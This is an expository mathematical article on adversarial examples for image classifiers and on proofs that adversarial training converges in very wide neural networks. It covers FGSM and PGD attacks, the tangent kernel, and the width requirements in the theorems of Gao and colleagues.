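# Adversarial examples and the convergence of adversarial training in overparameterised neural networks

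## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and very wide networks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a neural network's answer becomes wrong. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifting every pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

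The main defence is adversarial training, which at each step attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights to do better on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) against the strongest attacks they tried. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a wide enough network reaches a low loss against the attack used in training. The theorem relies on several definitions, some of which differ between papers.

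### What counts as a small change

Let $x$ be an input of $d$ numbers, $W$ the weights of the network and $f(W,x)$ its output. In most of the theory, the output is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class, and the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker may replace $x$ with $x+\delta$ if $\|\delta\|\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is the perturbation radius.

Researchers nearly always measure the perturbation $\delta$ in one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single entry, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\rho$ lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most $\rho$. Changing all $d$ entries by $\rho$ gives a perturbation of length $\rho\sqrt d$, so the same radius allows much larger changes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm than in the $\ell_2$ norm when $d$ is large.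 On CIFAR-10, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 of the pixel range, the usual choice. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d=3{,}072$ and the perturbation can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74 times the pixel range.

The ball of radius $\rho$ is a rough stand-in for "too small for a person to notice". Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the $\ell_\infty$ version on the grounds that 8-bit images discard everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to anything finer. But 8/255 is eight times coarser than that. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network, to measure how much attacks at 8/255 change an image. The average distance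 was 0.067, against 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG re-encoding and 0.074 for a crop of two pixels. The change was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Larger radii change the image more. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS distance is 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

The norm of a change to an image can also be a poor guide to how visible the change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible yet large in norm, while erasing a few important edges can be small in norm and plain to see. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Much of the norms' popularity comes from habit. *Should Adversarial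 Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because other papers did.

Nobody can compute true perceptual distance efficiently, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) builds attacks and defences on learned distances such as LPIPS. These may not be adequate measures of a "small" perturbation either, since the results of *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* are also a reason for caution about using neural-network representations for this purpose.

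The theorems mostly use norm balls, which are easy to reason about. Gao and colleagues let the attacker choose any point from a set of any shape around each example, and require only that the sets of two examples with different labels never touch. Otherwise, a single point could need both labels.

### Climbing the loss in one step or many

An attack is any procedure that takes a network and an input and returns a point within the perturbation radius. Write $\ell(f(W,x),y)$ for the loss, a number that is large when the output disagrees with the label. The attacker wants to raise it. Over a short distance the loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g=\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the input. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius, each term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i=\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

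$$x' = x+\rho\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(W,x),y)\big).$$

The predicted gain is $\rho\sum_i|g_i|$. If the entries of $g$ keep their typical size as $d$ grows, the gain grows in proportion to $d$, although no pixel changes by more than $\rho$. With an $\ell_2$ radius, the best perturbation points along the gradient, $\delta=\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$, and the predicted gain is $\rho\|g\|_2$.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so FGSM is the strongest possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with $\rho=0.25$, on pixels from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

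A deep network bends, and one long step can miss the best point. Projected gradient ascent takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the ball:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(W,x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ maps a point to the nearest point of the ball. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, it clips each coordinate to within $\rho$ of its original value. The method is usually called PGD, for projected gradient *descent*, because ascent on the loss is descent on its negative.

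Some papers follow the gradient of the output $f$ instead of the loss $\ell$. With a single output the choice hardly matters, because by the chain rule $\nabla_x\ell$ is a scalar multiple of $\nabla_x f$.

### Robust loss, surrogate loss and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's aim as a min-max problem. For $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_W L_*(W),\qquad L_*(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f(W,x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

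$L_*$ is the robust loss. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. When $L_*$ is close enough to zero, no attack within the radius, including any not yet invented, succeeds on any training example. Mądry and colleagues averaged over the whole distribution that examples come from, whereas Gao and colleagues average over the training set. A low robust training loss does not by itself imply a low robust test error, which is the error under attack on new examples.

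For a general network the inner maximum is out of reach. The loss is not concave in $\delta$, and gradient ascent carries no guarantee of finding the top. Training therefore works with the points that one particular attack $A$ returns, and with the surrogate loss on those points:

$$L_A(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(W,A(W,x_i)),y_i\big)\ \le\ L_*(W).$$

The gap depends on the attack. If the attack returns $x_i$ unchanged, $L_A$ is the ordinary training loss. FGSM is a more realistic attack. By training on FGSM examples, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But networks trained this way remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recount in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

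Adversarial training itself fits in four lines, with $\eta$ for the size of a training step:

1. Draw the starting weights $W_0$ at random.
2. Attack the current network on every example: $x_i'=A(W_t,x_i)$.
3. Holding the points $x_i'$ fixed, update $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_W\ell(f(W_t,x_i'),y_i)$.
4. Return to line 2 with the new weights.

The weights affect the surrogate loss both through the output at $x_i'$ and through the attack's choice of $x_i'$, but the update in line 3 ignores the second effect. If the attack found the true maximum, the update would still use the natural choice of gradient for the robust loss. With a heuristic attack, however, a tiny change in $W$ can make $x_i'$ jump, so the surrogate loss may not be continuous in $W$. Gao and colleagues therefore could not use the standard convergence arguments.

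### Two surfaces

Attacks climb the loss as a function of the $d$-dimensional input, with the weights fixed, while training descends the loss as a function of all the weights, with the inputs fixed. Good behaviour on one of these surfaces does not carry over to the other. Robey notes that training is typically overparameterised while the attacker's search has few parameters, so the attacker cannot rely on the benign surface that helps ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found encouraging evidence when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and the final losses clustered tightly. That evidence concerns the surface over inputs, so a proof that the weights converge needs a separate argument.

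The network in most of the theorems has two layers:

$$f(W,x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

It has $m$ neurons, and $m$ is its width. Each neuron has a weight vector $w_r$ of $d$ numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. The signs $a_r=\pm1$ stay as they are, so training changes only the $w_r$. The two gradients look alike on paper:

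$$\nabla_{w_r}f=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,x,\qquad \nabla_x f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,w_r.$$

Training uses the left-hand expression, one block for each neuron. The attack uses the right-hand one.

### The near-start regime

An overparameterised network has far more weights than training examples, and it can often fit the data without going far from its random start. Expand the output to first order in the weights:

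$$f(W,x)\approx f(W_0,x)+\big\langle \nabla_W f(W_0,x),\,W-W_0\big\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $W$ but nonlinear in $x$. When the approximation holds throughout training, the network is in the near-start regime. Many papers call this regime "lazy", after *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which defines it as the case where the paths of the model and its linearisation stay close until training stops.

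Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, use the simplest case to show why width makes the linear approximation accurate. The input is one number, each neuron has one weight and $\sigma$ is smooth. Each weight affects only its own neuron's term, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries $a_r\sigma''(w_rx)x^2/\sqrt m$. Its norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of $m$ terms of size about $1/m$, so it stays of order 1. The weights must therefore move an order-1 distance to change the output by an order-1 amount, however wide the network is. Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the linear approximation by half the second-derivative norm times the squared distance. This bound is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so making the network a hundred times wider reduces it to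 about a tenth.

Each weight moves only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the total movement does not shrink as $m$ grows, so "the weights barely move" can mean two things. For their two-layer network, Gao and colleagues compare against weights within a total distance $R$ of the start, where $R$ does not depend on $m$. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) require every neuron to stay within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its start, where $C_0$ is a constant. This limits the total movement to at most $C_0$, but a limit on total movement does not imply the per-neuron limit, because a few neurons can move far while the total stays modest.

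Scale matters as well as width. Chizat and colleagues show that for the square loss a model is lazy when

$$\|f(W_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(W_0)\|}{\|Df(W_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $D$ and $D^2$ stand for first and second derivatives in the weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor shrinks the fraction, and the first factor stays under control if the initial output is zero. An antisymmetric start achieves that. Gao and colleagues pair each neuron with a twin that has the same $w_r$ and the opposite sign $a_r$, so the network outputs zero everywhere before training. Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain the usual wide-network results, where the initial error is of order 1 and the fraction vanishes because of width. They also show that the linearity disappears if the network ends in a nonlinear function or contains a narrow layer.

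Practical networks probably do not train in the lazy regime. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional image classifiers into that regime, the classifiers performed worse than before and no better than some classical linear methods.

### The tangent kernel

In the near-start regime one function of two inputs governs training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it:

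$$K(x,z)=\big\langle\nabla_W f(W,x),\,\nabla_W f(W,z)\big\rangle .$$

It measures how much a weight step that raises the output at $z$ also raises it at $x$. They proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, $K$ settles to a fixed function and stays there during training. For the two-layer network above, with standard normal starting weights, the limit is

$$K(x,z)=(x\cdot z)\;\mathbb E_{w\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot z)\big].$$

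With ReLU, the expectation is the probability that a random $w$ has a positive inner product with both inputs, which is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For inputs of length 1, $K$ is ½ when the inputs are identical and falls to 0 as they become perpendicular.

A training step changes the output at any $x$ by about $-\eta\,\frac1n\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\ell'_i$, where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at example $i$. Adversarial training replaces each $x_i$ with an attacked point $x_i'$, which changes at every step.

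The kernel can represent the weighted sums $\sum_j c_jK(x,z_j)$, for any choice of points $z_j$, and suitable limits of such sums. These functions form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function's norm in this space equals the shortest distance the weights can move to produce it in the linearised network, starting from zero output. A function that changes sharply between similar inputs has a large norm, so the weights must move far to produce it.

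Ordinary data can be fitted exactly in this setting. Jacot and colleagues proved that in their set-up, which has bias terms and trains every layer, the limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. For any finite set of distinct points on the sphere and any target values, the kernel's function space then contains a function that fits them. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, derive a condition under which the full nonlinear network also has an exact fit close to the one its linearisation predicts. Under conditions of that kind, the training loss falls exponentially fast. Robust fitting requires correct values on $n$ whole balls, which contain infinitely many points, and positive definiteness does not guarantee that the space contains such a function. Gao and colleagues assume that it does.

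### Inputs of length 1 and inputs of length √d

Papers use different input lengths, and the choice changes most of the reported sizes. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put inputs on the sphere of radius 1 and give each entry of an initial weight vector variance 1. Bubeck and colleagues use inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and weight entries of variance $1/d$. The product $w_r\cdot x$ has the same distribution either way, so for independent neurons the two conventions describe the same random function in different units. The gradient with respect to the input and the step an attacker needs each differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ between the conventions.

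| Typical size in a random two-layer network | Wang and colleagues | Bubeck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input norm | $1$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| Norm of one neuron's weights | $\sqrt d$ | $1$ |
| Output | $1$ | $1$ |
| Input gradient | $\sqrt d$ | $1$ |
| $\ell_2$ step that flips the sign | $1/\sqrt d$ | $1$ |
| That step divided by the input norm | $1/\sqrt d$ | $1/\sqrt d$ |

Only the ratio in the last row allows a fair comparison of attack sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) states its result directly in this form, showing that the ratio of perturbation norm to input norm tends to zero while the perturbation still flips the sign of the network's output.

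For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8%. An $\ell_\infty$ radius can also be expressed as a fraction of the input's norm. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, the image has norm 27.7, and a change of 8/255 in every pixel has norm 1.74, which is 6% of the input. This percentage doesn't depend on the number of pixels, while $1/\sqrt d$ falls as the dimension grows, so a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius allows the attacker increasingly large changes relative to $1/\sqrt d$.

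## The 2019 proof that adversarial training converges

Proofs that ordinary training converges require the loss to change smoothly, or nearly so, as the weights change, but the surrogate loss can jump. For example, suppose a single training example at $x=0$ has label $+1$, an attacker can shift it by $\delta$, up to 1 in either direction, and a model with one weight $w$ has output $f(w,\delta)=w\delta+\delta^3$ at the shifted point. The slope with respect to $\delta$ at $\delta=0$ is $w$. FGSM steps in the direction that lowers the output, so it gives $\delta=1$ when $w$ is negative and $\delta=-1$ when $w$ is positive. Changing $w$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ therefore changes the output on the attacked point from 0.99, which is correct, to $-1.01$, which is wrong.

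This output is linear in $w$ when the attacked point is held fixed, so the jump comes entirely from the switch between the two attacked points. The robust loss has no jump because the worst point is $\delta=-1$ on both sides of $w=0$. FGSM does not find this point when $w$ is negative.

The standard convergence argument for wide networks uses the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of the network's $n$ training outputs with respect to the weights. In a wide enough network, its smallest singular value stays bounded away from zero, so the gradient of the loss is large whenever the loss is. If the loss is also smooth, each small step reduces it by a fixed fraction. In adversarial training, a step lowers the loss on the points just attacked, but the attack then returns new points, where the loss may be higher. Gao and colleagues add that the Jacobian need not have full rank in adversarial training.

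The proof tracks the distance between the current weights and those of a good robust network close to initialisation, rather than showing that the loss falls at every step. This distance shrinks whenever the current network does clearly worse than the good one, and it cannot shrink below zero.

### The theorem for deep networks

Their deep network has a fixed random matrix $A$ that turns the $d$ input numbers into $m$, then $H$ trained layers of $m$ ReLU neurons, then a fixed random output vector $a$:

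$$x^{(0)}=Ax,\qquad x^{(h)}=\sigma\big(W^{(h)}x^{(h-1)}\big),\qquad f(W,x)=a\cdot x^{(H)}.$$

All inputs, including adversarial ones, lie on the unit sphere. The loss must be convex in the network's output and have a bounded derivative. The Huber loss meets these conditions, but the squared loss does so only if the outputs are bounded.

Training must stay inside a ball around the random start,

$$B(R)=\Big\{W:\ \|W^{(h)}-W^{(h)}_0\|_F\le \tfrac{R}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ for every layer } h\Big\},$$

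where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the ordinary length of a matrix read as one long vector. After each gradient step, a projection pulls any layer that has left its ball straight back to the surface. A radius of $R/\sqrt m$ looks much tighter than the distance $R$ in the two-layer network, but the weights here are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so the two limits are comparable.

Let $W_*$ be the network in $B(R)$ with the lowest robust loss. Theorem 4.1 requires a width of at least order

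$$m\ \gtrsim\ \max\Big\{\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\varepsilon^7},\ d^2\Big\}.$$

Projected gradient descent with step size $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon/(mH^2)$ then reaches, within about $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps and with high probability over the random start,

$$\min_{0\le t\le T}L_A(W_t)\ \le\ L_*(W_*)+\varepsilon .$$

The surrogate loss on the left is measured with whichever attack $A$ the trainer used, and the robust loss on the right with the worst possible attack.

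In the first version of the paper, from June 2019, the theorem applied to smooth activations and a width of order $n\,2^{O(H)}/\varepsilon^2$, with the radius held fixed. The ReLU proof removes the exponential dependence on depth and the explicit factor $n$. The number of examples still matters indirectly, because more examples may require a larger $R$ before $B(R)$ contains a robust network.

### From one input to every input

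The proof requires the network to be almost linear in its weights throughout $B(R)$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song had already proved bounds of this kind for ordinary training, where the bounds only have to hold at the $n$ training inputs. In adversarial training, they have to hold throughout a continuous region, because the attacker can choose any point in it and the choice depends on the random weights.

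Gao and colleagues get around this by trading a change of input for a change of weights. Suppose the attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$. Define a new first trained layer

$$\widetilde W^{(1)}=W^{(1)}+\frac{W^{(1)}\big(x'^{(0)}-x^{(0)}\big)\,x^{(0)\top}}{\|x^{(0)}\|^2}.$$

Multiplying out gives $\widetilde W^{(1)}x^{(0)}=W^{(1)}x'^{(0)}$, so the network with weights $\widetilde W$ has the same output on $x$ as the network with weights $W$ has on $x'$. The change in this layer's weights is of the same order as $\|x'-x\|$, so a bound that holds at one input for all nearby weights also holds for all nearby inputs.

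"Nearby" here means within about $R/\sqrt m$, which is much less than a typical perturbation radius. The proof covers the sphere with about $(\sqrt m/R)^d$ balls of that size and applies the bound at each centre. The probability that the bound fails at a given centre is at most about $e^{-(mR)^{2/3}H}$, up to a constant in the exponent. To keep the total failure probability small, $m^{2/3}$ must outgrow $d$ times a logarithm. A width of order $d^2$ is more than enough, which is why $d^2$ appears in the theorem.

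The result is Lemma A.6. For any two weight settings $W_1,W_2$ in $B(R)$, any input on the sphere and any label,

$$\ell(f(W_2,x),y)\ \ge\ \ell(f(W_1,x),y)+\big\langle\nabla_W\ell(f(W_1,x),y),\,W_2-W_1\big\rangle-\kappa .$$

With $\kappa=0$, this would be the definition of a convex function, which never falls below its tangent planes. Here the function can fall below them by at most $\kappa$, which is of order $m^{-1/6}R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}$.

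The power $-1/6$ comes from the kink in ReLU. Its derivative is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so moving the weights changes the gradient mainly through neurons that switch on or off. Within $B(R)$, the share of neurons that switch is of order $(R/\sqrt m)^{2/3}$, which falls as $m^{-1/3}$, and the relative change in the gradient scales as the square root of that share. Halving $\kappa$ therefore requires a network about 64 times wider. In the two-layer network with a smooth activation, the corresponding error falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the width halves it.

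In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) say that the 2019 result covers only smooth activations and cannot handle perturbations that stay the same size as the width grows. Neither restriction applies to the ReLU proof, because Lemma A.6 holds at every point of the sphere at once. They may have had the first version in mind.

### The attack as an opponent

Near-convexity concerns the loss at a fixed input, but the attacked inputs change from step to step. Online learning, a branch of optimisation theory, deals with losses that change in this way. In each round a learner makes a choice, an opponent then reveals a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss and updates. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the example of an investor who divides her wealth among stocks each day before an adversary sets the day's returns.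 The theory makes no statistical assumption about the market.

A learner cannot guarantee a low loss against such an opponent, but it can limit its regret, which is the total loss it incurs minus the total that the best single fixed choice would have incurred over the same rounds. If the losses are convex, gradient descent keeps the regret of order $\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

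Adversarial training fits this pattern if the loss in round $t$ is

$$L_t(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(W,A(W_t,x_i)),y_i\big).$$

The attacked points depend on $W_t$, the weights at that step, and stay fixed as $W$ varies. So $L_t$ has none of the jumps of the surrogate loss, although the two agree at $W=W_t$. Adversarial training updates the weights with the exact gradient of $L_t$ at $W_t$, even though it ignores how the attack depends on the weights. The jumps affect only which function $L_t$ comes next, and regret bounds hold however the sequence is chosen.

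A regret bound compares the learner with a fixed choice, and the proof takes $W_*$. How does $W_*$ fare in round $t$? It faces points that the attack selected to fool $W_t$, a different network. Those points still lie within the permitted sets around the training examples, so they can do no more harm than the worst attack aimed at $W_*$ itself:

$$L_t(W_*)\ \le\ L_*(W_*)\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

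This one line brings the robust loss into the theorem. It holds for FGSM, PGD, random noise or no attack. The attack could change from step to step, since the proof depends only on where the points of $A$ lie.

### Summing the distances

Let $d_t=\|W_t-W_*\|_F$. Projection onto a convex set that contains $W_*$ never moves the weights away from $W_*$, so expanding the square after one step gives

$$d_{t+1}^2\ \le\ d_t^2+2\eta\,\big\langle\nabla L_t(W_t),\,W_*-W_t\big\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla L_t(W_t)\|^2 .$$

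By Lemma A.6, the inner product is at most $L_t(W_*)-L_t(W_t)+\kappa$. Replacing $L_t(W_*)$ with the larger $L_*(W_*)$, and using a bound of order $mH^2$ on the squared gradient, turns this into

$$d_{t+1}^2\ \le\ d_t^2-2\eta\big(L_A(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\big)+2\eta\kappa+O(\eta^2mH^2).$$

If the surrogate loss at step $t$ exceeds $L_*(W_*)$ by more than the error terms, the weights move closer to $W_*$. Adding up $T$ steps cancels all the intermediate distances. The starting distance squared is of order $R^2/m$, so

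$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_A(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\ \le\ O\Big(\frac{R^2}{m\eta T}\Big)+\kappa+O(\eta mH^2).$$

Each term on the right needs to be of order $\varepsilon$. The last term gives a step size of $\varepsilon/(mH^2)$, and the first then gives $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Solving $\kappa\le\varepsilon$ for the width gives $R^8H^{15}/\varepsilon^6$ times $\log^3m$. The stated $R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7$ has an extra factor of $RH/\varepsilon$, which is enough to absorb the logarithm.

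The argument bounds the average over all steps, which is slightly stronger than the theorem's statement about the best step. The convergence it proves is slower than the geometric convergence of ordinary training. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of steps, whereas under geometric convergence it would add only a constant number.

### Two layers, no projection

Practitioners do not project the weights back towards their random starting values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, call this step artificial, and Gao and colleagues conjecture that it is unnecessary in practice. Gao and colleagues remarked in the first version of their paper that two-layer networks do not need it, and in the later version they proved convergence for two-layer networks without projection (Theorem 5.1).

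The network is the two-layer one with an antisymmetric start:

$$f(W,x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m/2}a_r\big(\sigma(w_r\cdot x)-\sigma(\bar w_r\cdot x)\big),\qquad \bar w_r=w_r\ \text{ before training.}$$

The first training step moves the twins by equal amounts in opposite directions. If $w_r$ moves by $u$ and $\bar w_r$ by $-u$, the twins' starting outputs cancel but their linear terms add, so the pair's contribution inside the sum goes from zero to about $2a_r\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$.

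The initial output is set to zero to make a good $W_*$ easier to find near the start; the convergence proof does not use this property. An ordinary random network outputs values of order 1, and $W_*$ would have to cancel that random function over every perturbation ball as well as fit the labels. Very small starting weights would also make the output nearly zero, but *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019), the source of the name "antisymmetrical initialization", warns that such weights can shrink the tangent kernel and move training out of the near-start regime.

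Chizat and colleagues also obtain a zero output by subtracting two identical halves of a network. For deep networks, *A type of generalization error* shows that if only the last layer's neurons are duplicated, the kernel contributions of all but the last two layers vanish. This problem does not arise in two-layer networks.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that $\sigma'$ is Lipschitz, meaning that the activation's slope changes at a bounded rate. Softplus and the quadratic ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, satisfy this, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero. $B(R)$ is now the set of weights within total distance $R$ of the initial weights. Suppose the width is at least of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, and also at least of order $d$, which is needed to bound the gradient. Then plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon$ reaches $L_A(W_t)\le L_*(W_*)+\varepsilon$ at some step $t\le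 T$, where $T$ is of order $\sqrt m/\eta$. At the smallest permitted width, $T$ is about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$.

Smoothness makes near-convexity easy to prove. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes by at most $O(1/\sqrt m)$ times the distance moved, at every input on the sphere, so there is no need to cover the sphere with small balls. The error is now proportional to the squared distance between the two weight settings, and the recursion becomes

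$$d_t^2\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac{c\eta}{\sqrt m}\Big)d_{t-1}^2-2\eta\big(L_A(W_{t-1})-L_*(W_*)\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

for a constant $c$. Without a projection, that first factor could compound. Let $S_t=(1+c\eta/\sqrt m)^t$ be its accumulated size. Dividing each line by $S_t$ and summing gives

$$\min_{i<t}L_A(W_i)-L_*(W_*)\ \le\ O(\eta)+\frac{c\,\big(d_0^2-d_t^2/S_t\big)}{2\sqrt m\,(1-1/S_t)} .$$

Gao and colleagues train for $T=\sqrt m/(c\eta)$ steps, so that $S_t$ never exceeds $e\approx2.72$. They then ask whether the weights ever move further than $3R$ from their initial values.

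If they never do, we take $t=T$. The starting distance $d_0$ is at most $R$, so the fraction is of order $R^2/\sqrt m$, and the width condition makes that at most of order $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the weights first leave the $3R$ ball at step $t$. Since $W_*$ is within $R$ of the start, the weights are now more than $2R$ away from $W_*$. The numerator of the fraction is then at most $R^2-4R^2/e$, or about $-0.47R^2$. This makes the fraction negative, so some earlier step had a surrogate loss within $O(\eta)$ of $L_*(W_*)$. Where the weights go after that step does not matter, because the theorem concerns the best step. Any radius above about $2.65R$ would also make the numerator negative.

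For ReLU networks with two layers, Zhang and colleagues later removed the projection by a more direct route. In their scaling, a training step moves each neuron by at most $\eta m^{-1/3}$, so $T$ steps move it by at most $\eta Tm^{-1/3}$. With their choices of $\eta$ and $T$, this is of order $R^2/(\varepsilon m^{2/3})$, while their near-linearity lemma allows a movement of up to $m^{-5/8}$. The exponents $2/3$ and $5/8$ differ by only $1/24$, so the width must be at least of order $(R^2/\varepsilon)^{24}$. Another condition requires a width of at least order $n^8$. Both bounds are polynomial, as Zhang and colleagues intended, but extremely large.

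### What the width formulas give

The following values come from the formulas of Gao and colleagues, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $R=1$ and all hidden constants set to 1. They show how the requirements scale and are not estimates of the width needed in practice.

| | Deep ReLU, $H=1$ | Deep ReLU, $H=2$ | Two layers, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | $10^7$ | $6.6\times10^{11}$ | $100$ |
| Training steps | $100$ | $400$ | $100$ |
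| Width multiplies by, if $R$ doubles | $512$ | $512$ | $16$ |
| Width multiplies by, if $\varepsilon$ halves | $128$ | $128$ | $4$ |

For CIFAR-10, the separate requirement of $d^2$ is 9.4 million, just under the first entry. At $H=2$, each trained matrix would have about $4\times10^{23}$ weights. The two-layer column looks modest mostly because $R$ is 1, and the theorem gives no reason to think a robust network exists that close to initialisation.

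Adding a second trained layer multiplies the required width by 65,536. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Gao and colleagues objected to this growth with depth when it was still exponential. Depth can only make the bound worse, although in practice it often helps. The reviewer gave the example of the XOR function, which a deep enough network can compute with a constant width, so a better theory would measure the width that the target function needs at a given depth. Gao and colleagues concede in their list of limitations that the analysis uses no feature of the architecture except its width, and nothing about how the data fit the network. The reviewer also saw no testable prediction in the theory that could guide experiments.

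### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems concern the best step, and the last step may be worse. This restriction is mild because the trainer can keep the weights with the lowest surrogate loss. Adversarial training already computes that loss at every step, at least if each step uses all $n$ examples, as the theorems assume.

The restriction to training examples is more serious. Gao and colleagues remark that robustness seems even harder to achieve on new examples than on the training set, and that extra capacity helps much less there. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), fitting ordinary training data exactly in the near-start regime can make the risk under attack on fresh inputs diverge.

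Li and Telgarsky proved a bound on robust test error for two-layer ReLU networks, using a similar comparison with a reference network near initialisation. They replace the projection with early stopping, ending training once the weights have moved more than twice an assumed bound on the distance to the reference network. Their linearisation error has the same powers as $\kappa$, namely $R^{4/3}$ and $m^{-1/6}$. But another term in the bound grows like $\sqrt{\rho m/n}$, so for a fixed perturbation radius $\rho$ the number of examples must grow faster than the width. Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't require this because it bounds training loss, and widening the network never weakens such a bound.

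Li and Telgarsky also assume an attack that always finds the worst point. If Gao and colleagues made the same assumption, $L_A$ would equal $L_*$ and their theorem would bound the robust training loss. With a real attack, it bounds only the loss against that attack, so it is consistent with FGSM-trained networks failing against multi-step attacks.

Gao and colleagues list this among their limitations and ask whether training with one attack could guarantee a low loss against a larger family of attacks. Li and Telgarsky similarly ask whether training with PGD could give a guarantee against optimal attacks, or at least against PGD itself. Gao and colleagues had already given the guarantee against PGD itself for the training loss, since their theorem allows PGD on the left-hand side. Both questions were open for test error.

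Finally, the bound is relative to $W_*$. If every network in $B(R)$ has a high robust loss, adversarial training can satisfy the theorem and still produce a poor network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the best robust loss in the ball could be large. A larger $R$ admits better networks, but the required width grows as $R^9$ or $R^4$. Gao and colleagues obtain a small $L_*(W_*)$ by assuming that the tangent kernel's function space contains a robust classifier, though one reviewer doubted that this was likely to hold for such a complicated kernel. Gao and colleagues expect that the radius needed in practice is smaller than their approximation argument requires.

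## Whether a robust network exists close to the random start

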